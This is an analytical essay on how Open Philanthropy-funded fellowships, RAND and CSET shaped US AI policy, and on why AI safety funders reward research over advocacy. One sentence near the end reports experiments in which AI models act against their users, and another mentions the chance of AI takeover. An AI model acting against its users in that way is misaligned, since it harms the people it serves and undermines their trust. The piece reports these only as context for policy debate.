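The grants up to May 2023 appear in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Horizon's $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, another nonprofit run by Moskovitz and Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy announced the $6 million gift itself, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces the text of the last grant. The list is incomplete, since the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, also received several grants to study the dangers of advanced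 AI.

Jason Matheny has been involved in most of this. He was the founding director of CSET at Georgetown University, then held senior technology posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He now runs RAND, a large research organisation that has worked for the federal government for 75 years. Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend RAND's two 2023 grants and the later $6 million. He has also sat on Horizon's advisory board, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

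A RAND spokesman told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. That may well be true, but donors can still have influence by choosing whom to fund. A donor who picks a leader whose judgement he trusts has no reason to interfere afterwards. The grant pays for more of what that leader already wanted to do, much as a lobbyist's free drafting helps a legislator who already agrees with him.

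### How a Horizon fellowship works

Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, worked briefly as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped to launch CSET. While recruiting there, he met people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and employers saw them as a risk. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he could find few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy ran the fellowship's first cycle itself because Zwetsloot had no legal entity of his own, and Horizon then became a separate nonprofit.

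Successful applicants get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policy is made and how to write for officials. They then talk to congressional offices, agencies and think tanks that want a fellow, and both sides must agree to the match. Placements last one or two years, and a fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government. In 2023 Horizon paid most fellows $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot wanted the pay low enough that fellows would still accept an ordinary government salary afterwards.

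The host gets a full-time specialist without paying the salary, which matters to a congressional office with a tight budget. The fellow gets experience that is otherwise hard to get, and often a permanent job. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, and the Washington Examiner found two fellows who had worked on export controls and were then offered jobs that kept them in government.

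Zwetsloot says that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised to value ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview.

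Even without screening, a programme that effective altruists founded and paid for will probably attract more applicants who share their concerns, though the size of this effect is unclear. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

### What Politico found in October 2023

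Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of "more than a dozen" AI fellows through Horizon. That number covers Congress, federal agencies and think tanks together. The article identified six congressional offices with a current or former fellow:

- Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three colleagues Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation
- Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI
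- The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee

It also placed fellows at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND and CSET. Photographs showed the fellows from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices inside the first of Schumer's closed AI Insight Forums.

The fellows' work on AI bills varied. Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. This fits an Axios (2023) list of influential Republican aides, published that July, which named two of Young's permanent staff as the leads on his AI legislation. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Rounds's office did not reply, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on his plan to license AI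 developers.

A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Politico's evidence was weaker than that claim. It reported the placements and cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed drafting legislation among the things fellows would do, but it did not identify a provision that any fellow had written.

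Critics complained about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy work, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said the AI industry was in effect "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

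Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. These answers address the charge of profit-seeking fairly well, but not the concern about loyalty. People who sit on a company's board or are married to someone there may trust it more than they should, whether or not they own shares.

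The other complaint was that fear of future catastrophe would push present harms off the agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried about bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give technology one burst of attention and then move on, so time spent on extinction risk would leave less for present harms. RAND's spokesman said analysts could study both.

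Venkatasubramanian's argument is plausible for Congress, where committee time is scarce, but it fits the executive branch less well. Two weeks after the article appeared, President Biden signed an order on AI that had separate sections on workers, civil rights and privacy, as well as rules on the most powerful models.

### Fellows paid by technology companies

Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a programme with much more direct links to industry. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for 50 years, had set up a group of six AI fellows in about two months. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money. The fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark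 Kelly. Heinrich and Rounds therefore each had one fellow supported by Open Philanthropy money and another from a programme partly funded by AI companies.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the group to the AAAS over dinner and asked friends at the companies to pay for it. He said he had acted on his own initiative. The AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows went. Horizon contributed $150,000.

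Stretton's complaint about industry staffers fits this programme better than it fits Horizon, because the companies themselves funded it. But the same defence applies to both programmes, since neither set of donors chose the fellows or their offices, and nobody has produced instructions from a donor to a fellow.

TechCongress, which has sent nearly 100 fellows to Congress since its founding in 2015, funds such posts differently. Its founder, Travis Moore, was once an aide with questions about a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer them, so he asked a large technology company, which made him uneasy. TechCongress now refuses corporate money and is wary of applicants who want to work on only one technology. Two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third can. Private money has also reached the White House. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described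 how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff at the White House science office while he was investing in AI companies.

All these programmes exist because Congress employs so few technical experts. Moore blames the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical subjects. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, points out that fellows do little to fix the shortage, since most leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them.

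### Licensing proposals in the Senate

A fellow's presence in an office shows only an opportunity to influence its work. Drafts, emails and admissions are better evidence, and some exists for proposals to license advanced AI. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and effective altruist who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed licensing plan to several people at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and explained that the plan was not yet final.

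That September, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that included licences for developers of advanced AI. The framework broadly matched Alstott's earlier request. Matheny and Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security whose work Open Philanthropy had funded, also recommended licensing.

But Blumenthal and Hawley could easily have gotten the idea from Altman, who called for a licensing agency in May before their own subcommittee, which Blumenthal chaired with Hawley as its senior Republican. Tracing the framework to Alstott's confidential RAND paper would require finding wording that appears in both but not in Altman's public proposal, and nobody has published such a comparison.

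Leaders of the companies Open Philanthropy favoured disagreed about licensing. Altman supported it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June because it looked to him "like picking winners". Raji thought licences would protect the largest firms, while Levine thought the costs would fall mainly on those firms. Congress never passed a licensing law.

Two weeks after the framework came out, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on advanced technology and national security. Two of the three witnesses, Alstott from RAND and Dewey Murdick from CSET, came from organisations with large Open Philanthropy grants (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The hearing is good evidence of agenda-setting, since the grants had helped pay for the expertise that put those witnesses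 in front of senators. However, Romney's wording suggests that he was already frightened before they testified.

### The reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to Longterm Wiki, the order also required reports on very large computing clusters and drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national security.

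Six weeks earlier, Alstott (2023) had given the Senate six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He wanted companies to report large computing clusters to the government, and he suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations for requiring developers to protect their models from theft.

The matching number is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Alstott described 10^26 as several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system. An official who wanted a round number just above what any existing model had used would also have chosen 10^26, even without reading his testimony.

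RAND's own statements are better evidence. Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action he expected the following week. He was describing RAND's success to his own staff, so he may have exaggerated somewhat. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cited a second Politico investigation, from December 2023. It found that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which contains the reporting rules. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described this work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

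According to both descriptions, the White House had RAND's written suggestions before the order was signed. No one has shown a comparable link between any Horizon fellow and any bill. RAND very probably influenced Section 4, but how much is uncertain without the successive drafts, because officials may have asked RAND to put into words something they had already decided. They could easily have asked, since Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked at the White House and RAND routinely writes for the government.

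Cruz went further and overstated the match by claiming that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott had proposed independent assessments before, during and after training, and government power to hold back a model that failed. The order only required developers to report the results of their own safety tests, and it gave nobody the power to stop a release. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although most of its money comes from a fortune made from Facebook.

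The order assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to work out how to test AI models. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that the House Science Committee sent a letter in December 2023 objecting to NIST's approach and to the possible influence of research from groups like RAND. Politico had listed that committee among the offices with a Horizon fellow, so having a fellow evidently did not commit an office to the network's side.

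### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, a policy on which someone from the network held real authority. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records released under the Freedom of Information Act showing that Matheny, while at the White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help shape AI policy. The news outlet Semafor later called Buchanan a key architect of the restrictions.

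There is little doubt that Buchanan had influence, since he was an official making policy. It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy, which funded his former employer, Georgetown, had any. Georgetown kept paying his salary while he worked in the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his time there. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also had many allies with no link to effective altruism, national security hawks who wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military.

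The evidence that the controls were a favour to Anthropic is weaker still. It consists of Moskovitz's 2021 investment in the company and a letter in which Anthropic urged the government to keep the controls. Anthropic sent the letter after Donald Trump took office in 2025, more than two years after the controls began, so it isn't evidence of what the company wanted when officials wrote them. The Trump administration later rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports anyway.

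The evidence on Horizon fellows and chip controls mostly shows where the fellows worked, rather than what they did there. By Horizon's own account, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls". Another studied export controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow in August 2025, when he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final version.

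### Did the network provoke its own opposition?

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the best-known criticism of this approach from someone who shares the network's concerns. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its own power. His examples included raising large sums, gaining influence inside governments, and preferring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants. He thought the community sought more power than most advocacy groups do because its members judge actions by their results, believe time is short, and concentrate on persuading elites. He granted that nobody can achieve much without some power, and he did not accuse anyone of selfishness.

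Ngo also argued that outsiders can't check a group's motives, so they judge it by how much power it is gaining, even when its arguments are good. He said the reactions to this already included conspiratorial journalism, attacks on billionaire philanthropy and a movement to accelerate open-source AI. He advised safety advocates to put more effort into informing the public and preventing concentrations of power, and to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. Above all, he wanted advocates to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because he thought this leads people to try to control everyone else.

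The usual reply is that the opposition would have come anyway. Companies had money at stake, many technologists disliked regulation on principle, and accelerationists would have fought any rule that slowed progress, however modestly its supporters behaved. Some readers also found it odd to hear this argument from Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, a company seeking far more power than any advocacy group. He had partly anticipated this objection, writing that people already expect companies to seek power and are suspicious of them for it.

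A later reviewer of the post accepted Ngo's facts but thought he had underestimated how hard it is to keep any prominent issue in American politics from dividing the parties. On this view, advocates need public attention to get laws passed, and that attention brings polarisation whether or not the advocates look power-hungry.

The critics seem right about the companies. IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz had commercial reasons to fight licensing in 2024, and would have had them even if Horizon had placed no fellows. Ngo has a stronger case about the form the opposition took. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) attacked the appointment of Paul Christiano to lead AI safety work at NIST and identified him as a leader of effective altruism. Cruz's letter relied on the grants, the board seats and the fellowships. There really were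 grants, board seats and a draft that its author had asked people to keep off the internet, so opponents could argue that a secretive group of billionaires' protégés had written the rules.

### Revocation, and the network in 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Fortune (2025) reported that his administration objected to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", which it said would stifle innovation. This was an objection to regulation, and it would have applied equally if RAND had not been involved in the order. The revocation also shows the limits of influencing policy through the White House. Well-placed experts can get text into an executive order much faster than into a statute, but the next president can remove it in a day.

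In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, some of whose tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's order sets up voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models but does not require licensing. The AI Now Institute, which tends to stress the industry's present harms and market power, complains that the White House has shown only participating companies its framework for reviewing models before release.

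By then, most of Biden's senior AI staff had left for universities and think tanks, and a few for AI companies, according to Pirate Wires. As fears about AI and cybersecurity grew, an administration hostile to the original order had moved towards government review of frontier models without those staff. This makes it more likely that some such review would have come eventually even if Open Philanthropy had funded nobody, though officials in 2026 could borrow from work that people in the network had already done.

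The network has adapted fairly well to Republican government. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. Supporters of such programmes can also point to a growing need for them. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues that Congress lacks independent experts, and that AI companies' briefings increasingly fill the gap as their lobbying budgets rise.

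Matheny still runs RAND, where Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant is paying for Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from them personally, but while the charity holds them, the money available for its grants will rise and fall with the value of a company that AI rules affect.

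## What earns status in AI policy work, and what does that leave undone?

The specialists whom Open Philanthropy's grants brought to Washington have careers to build, so they pay attention to what employers, funders and peers reward. Several people who work on AI safety policy say that the field rewards research and neglects advocacy, so good proposals never reach a legislator. Their reports of what gets rewarded are fairly consistent, but there is much less evidence that these rewards changed which rules governments considered.

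### Who hands out status

AI policy specialists work for companies, governments, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and many move between them. In the nonprofit sector, a small group decides who gets paid. One estimate from inside the field is that 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants, together directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), a study of the wider profession, the sociologist Thomas Medvetz argues that a policy expert has to be part scholar, part political aide, part fundraiser and part publicist, without fully becoming any of them. An analyst who looks like a lobbyist loses a scholar's authority, but officials stop paying attention to one who writes only for scholars. A research paper therefore helps a think tank even if few officials read it, because it shows that the think tank isn't just a lobby.

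Medvetz wrote before AI policy existed as a profession, but people in it describe something similar. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he wrote that officials invite CeSIA into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and that pure advocacy groups can only get so far in international institutions. If he is right, officials as well as funders reward research.

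*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues, is the best-known sociological study of AI safety. They argue that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one community, which sustains itself by recruiting members and producing knowledge at the same time. They examined how this happens in online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. A newcomer might read the forums, take career advice, win an essay prize and then get a research job, with members of the same community judging the work at each step.

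People on that route earn credit mostly for written work that their peers can grade, and a meeting with a congressional aide produces nothing comparable. But Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community produces knowledge, so they were bound to find a lot of research and forecasting. We can't learn from their study how the same people rank a good lobbyist.

Segerie ranks research well above advocacy in status. He complains that "there is no h-index for minds changed", the h-index being a common measure of how often other scholars cite a researcher. He also argues that researchers earn credit for saying something new, while officials tend to believe a claim after several independent people have repeated it. Funders, he adds, may turn down the third group with the same message because the first two already cover it. To show how little one conversation does, he cites work by David Broockman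 and Joshua Kalla on long doorstep conversations, which moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. That small effect supports repeating a message, but a sceptical funder could also take it as a reason to doubt that meetings achieve much.

Training also favors research over advocacy. A former staff member of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, counted more than ten fellowships that train AI safety researchers and none that leads directly into advocacy. Horizon places its fellows in government offices and think tanks rather than advocacy groups.

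Most of these accounts come from people who run or have worked for groups that would gain if funders changed their minds. Segerie admits that he has "skin in this game". He also reproduces a survey from a February 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders, who ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. Perhaps the leaders don't reward what they say they value, or perhaps advocacy was already gaining status when Segerie wrote.

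### Three researchers for every advocate

The most detailed version of the complaint is *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven essays by Jason Green-Lowe, who directed CAIP. He argues that AI developers have bad incentives, because a company keeps the profits from releasing a risky model early while everyone shares the danger. In his view, only political pressure can fix this problem, though research can describe it. He estimated that the United States had more than three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and fewer than 60 full-time advocates in all.

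He thinks policy ideas don't spread by themselves, because legislators' staff have no time to look for them. He imagines an aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics, each with 25 competing proposals. That leaves an hour a year for each proposal, or perhaps half an hour after interruptions. The numbers are illustrative, but his own meetings are consistent with his argument. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn from him that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

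Green-Lowe ranks work by how far it is from changing AI developers' incentives. Passing a law changes them directly. Persuading legislators is one step away, drafting a bill is two, commenting on someone else's proposal is three, and general analysis of AI's risks is four. Work at each further step helps only if enough people are doing the work one step closer. A building crew of 1,000 can use a full-time surveyor, but in a crew of two, both people should be building. He puts much of the field's research three or four steps away and would like most of its staff to work one step away.

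Researchers are useful to more people than those few dozen advocates, contrary to what the building analogy assumes. Officials, aides and journalists also use research, and some of them call its authors. In the best-documented case of the safety network influencing the text of a rule, RAND staff, most of whom would count as researchers by job title, sent the White House draft language for Biden's 2023 executive order.

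Green-Lowe classified people by the job titles on relevant organisations' websites and on LinkedIn. He counted "researchers", "fellows" and "policy analysts" as researchers, and staff in government relations, communications and engagement as advocates. He split managers according to what their teams did, and divided support staff in proportion to their organisation's work. He left out government employees, most professors and students, people working on the technical side of AI safety, and anyone who wanted companies to make all the decisions about AI. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He called his decisions about individuals snap judgements and was confident only that the true ratio was between 3 and 4 to 1.

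He did not publish the list of names, because some of the organisations prefer to look like general-purpose think tanks, although he offered to show it privately to people with a good reason to see it. Outsiders therefore can't easily recount it, but they can test how much the ratio depends on his choices:

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
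| Add CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, half as effectively as advocates | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, equally effectively | 182.25 | 76 | 2.4 |
| Researchers spend 20% of their time on advocacy, equally effectively | 162 | 96.25 | 1.7 |
| Advocates spend 20% of their time on research | 213.65 | 44.6 | 4.8 |
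| Add 64 researchers at three British organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

The third row is Green-Lowe's own adjustment, which he rounded to 180 and 65. He left out CAIP's staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. He also left out the British researchers, although he thought much of their work applied to the United States.

The ratio depends mostly on how researchers spend their time. If they spent 36% of it on advocacy, the two totals would be equal. Green-Lowe doubts they spend nearly that much. He says part-time advocates get less practice and can't justify paying for an office near the Capitol or the specialist services that full-time lobbyists use. He suggests that researchers who think they influence policy ask themselves which officials they have spoken to that month and what those officials will now do differently. Nobody has put that question to all 200 researchers.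 A survey of how they spend their time would be more informative than another count of job titles.

In 2026 Segerie put the ratio of researchers to advocates in American AI safety at about 3.6 to 1. His footnote credits the totals, 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, to Green-Lowe, so this is not a second count. Segerie also writes that only about a fifth of the roughly 500 people in AI safety governance are "knocking on doors". That is about the share the American ratio implies, and he gives no separate count for the rest of the world.

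Segerie notes that the climate movement is about a hundred times larger than AI safety, but neither man compares the ratio of researchers to advocates with that of another field. A ratio of 3.6 to 1 would be unremarkable if climate or nuclear policy also employed three researchers for every advocate, but unusual if those fields employed more advocates than researchers. Segerie would like one advocate, or even three, for each researcher, based on his judgement of what AI policy lacks.

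### Proposals without a champion

Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had turned into detailed legal text or taken to legislators. His list is the most direct evidence that professional rewards affected which policies were ready for legislators to consider. If researchers gain more from proposing a new idea than from drafting an old one, unfinished proposals should accumulate, and he says they have.

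Unpassed proposals could have piled up for reasons other than a lack of advocates. Congress passes so few AI bills that a proposal with a full-time champion would probably also have failed. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus, is a useful test because it had supporters and a bill. Segerie calls it a reasonable and fairly cheap measure that specialists have wanted for years, and the Trump administration mentioned it in its AI Action Plan. In 2024, CAIP was the only group listed as endorsing a screening bill, and Congress still has not made screening mandatory. More advocates might have helped, but the bill may also have failed for the same reasons most bills do.

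To show that status changed the outcome, someone would need to find a proposal that a legislator was willing to sponsor but that stalled because the people who could have drafted it chose to write papers instead. Nobody seems to have documented such a case.

### Why funders pay for research

Green-Lowe blames the funders' own backgrounds. He looked up the people who handle AI safety grants at five major funders. He counted one person as a clear expert in political advocacy, five doubtful cases as half an expert each, and ten people with a little political experience as 15% of an expert each, for a total of five. By a similar method he found the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers, or almost four for every political expert. Without the partial credits, the count would be 15 researchers and one political expert.

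This matches the ratio among the people they fund, and he concludes that grantmakers favour the kind of work they know. But the preference for research could have come first, since a funder who had decided that research was the best use of the money would hire researchers to choose among proposals.

The lack of feedback on policy grants makes his argument more convincing. A charity that pays for malaria prevention can count malaria cases, but nobody can observe how much a policy paper or a meeting reduced the chance of a disaster. Grantmakers therefore rely on judgement, and a former researcher will find a paper easier to judge than a lobbyist's account of a conversation. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that its approach could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people". It hired someone with substantial political expertise in April 2025.

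Tax rules on lobbying also favor research over advocacy, because they make 501(c)(4) groups harder to fund than charities. Even a funder who admired lobbyists and researchers equally would find researchers easier to fund. The former CAIP staff member estimates that such rules make about 38% of American giving unavailable to these groups, and guesses that about 2.5% of AI safety money, perhaps $20 million a year, goes to direct advocacy. The 2.5% figure is very rough, with a stated range of 1% to 15%, because many funders don't publish their political grants.

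Funders can also defend the balance by pointing out that for a long time they did not know what to ask for. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that specialists disagreed on how best to respond to AI, and that he was unsure even whether speeding up its development would be good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies. People hired as researchers when the questions were open will still have research jobs a few years later, so the ratio in 2025 partly reflects what made sense earlier.

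Green-Lowe accepts that the field needed this early work but thinks the work is finished. He argues that, despite any remaining uncertainty, a company about to release a billion-dollar model should need a second opinion from an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or an internal researcher with legal protection. People like Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reply that governments in a hurry write bad rules that are hard to remove. Segerie thinks the two sides disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of AI taking over at about one in two will accept a clumsy law, while someone who thinks it remote will prefer to wait.

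Funders also worry that advocacy will make AI safety partisan. The usual example is Biden's executive order, which Republicans opposed largely because it was his. But outside influence on that order came from experts working quietly with officials, not from a public campaign, so the example counts against research-led influence at least as much as against advocacy. Green-Lowe's rule was to endorse bills only if they had sponsors from both parties.

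The best argument for research may be that it gives advocates credible evidence to show people. Segerie, who wants far more advocacy, bases all his presentations to policymakers on the same experiments, in which AI models act against their users. He says nothing else demonstrates the danger as well. Research may also influence officials in ways that a count of meetings or amendments would miss. Carol Weiss argued in *Research for Policy's Sake* (1977) that officials seldom apply one study to one decision, and that research more often slowly changes the ideas they use to define a problem. If AI governance papers work that way, Green-Lowe's ranking undervalues the most general ones. However, anyone whose papers have had no visible effect has a strong interest in accepting Weiss's argument.

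### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP asked Congress for more than most safety groups did. Its model bill would have required licences for the most capable AI systems, had independent auditors evaluate them, and given the government emergency powers. It also drafted smaller measures on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for advanced models. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and gave eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. According to Green-Lowe, all this cost about $2 million.

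In the spring of 2025, Green-Lowe announced that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. It did not find enough. According to its website, CAIP ceased most active operations as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of important federal bills and a network of grassroots supporters. Restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least about $900,000 in total.

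The former staff member says nobody really knows whether the work had any effect. Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. The edits would be good evidence of influence if someone could compare the drafts, but the staff member doesn't name the bills. CAIP also endorsed Congressman Tom Kean Jr., who later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their security commitments in words similar to CAIP's questionnaire for candidates.

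CAIP made mistakes of its own. The former staff member says it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. Green-Lowe later conceded that perhaps he should have publicised the work sooner on the forums that safety donors read. He still thought funders had given too much weight to one early leader's loss of interest, which he said was mostly for private reasons.

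Green-Lowe published the funders' replies. Open Philanthropy, which gave the most informative one, praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". It found CAIP's lobbying record too weak to meet the "especially high bar" it sets for 501(c)(4) groups because of their tax disadvantages. It also said that several other groups were now doing good work with too few donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, likewise said that it had more promising options than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had paid for some of CAIP's earlier work, admitted that he had relied mainly on what people in Washington told him.

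Open Philanthropy's reply doesn't fit a simple preference for research over advocacy. Open Philanthropy compared CAIP with other advocacy groups and had already recommended a large grant to one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its complaint was almost the reverse of Green-Lowe's, since it thought CAIP was better at developing policy than at lobbying. The reply could still fit Green-Lowe's wider claim if grantmakers with little political experience can't tell a good lobbyist from a bad one.

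Green-Lowe objected most to the lack of a standard for comparing projects. Donors told him that other groups achieved more for the money but would not say which results those groups delivered for less. One grantmaker had suggested to him that funders compare projects in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe. He sent a possible donor a 15-page estimate in those units, but no funder told him how many microdooms per dollar it wanted. Another grantmaker defended the vagueness, arguing that a group could arrange hundreds of useless meetings if it knew its funder was counting them. That risk is real, but a funder could explain a refusal without publishing a target in advance.

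The closure shows that a small group with a radical programme and a troubled start could not persuade several funders. It is weak evidence about advocacy in general, because other advocacy groups were growing at the time.

### A few groups and a lot of new money

By 2026 some people were more worried about who received advocacy money than about how little there was. Anton Leicht argued in *The Flood* (2026) that a handful of organisations dominate AI safety advocacy in Washington and mostly share one strategy. Employees of AI companies were about to become rich when their employers went public, and many would want to fund AI policy work. Only groups with experienced political staff, a lobbying arm or a link to a super PAC could absorb the money quickly. Those groups would gain connections and a track record, which would help them raise more.

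Leicht thinks this also narrows what politicians feel able to propose. When two members of Congress published a draft bill in 2026 that combined federal safety rules with limits on state AI laws, prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against one of its sponsors. A politician considering another unorthodox compromise might now keep quiet. Leicht admits he liked the draft, and he doubts it would have passed anyway. He does not identify a politician who dropped a proposal for this reason.

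He fairly presents the case for concentrating money in a single coalition. Money spread over many small groups may achieve nothing, while a single coalition can choose its targets and hold its allies together. But he thinks this overrates what extra money buys. Once a group has a message that suits a certain kind of politician, and a few politicians who will repeat it, he expects further money to go to expensive election fights, where opponents can undo its effect with far less. He would rather fund groups that conservatives, populists and pro-technology moderates could each trust.

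How concentrated the field is depends on whether one measures aims, team size or tactics. The former CAIP staff member listed seven other American advocacy groups in 2025, with aims ranging from better security for AI chips to a treaty banning AI more capable than humans. That is more variety than Leicht's description suggests. But Americans for Responsible Innovation had the largest team by that account, and groups with different aims can still use the same tactics.

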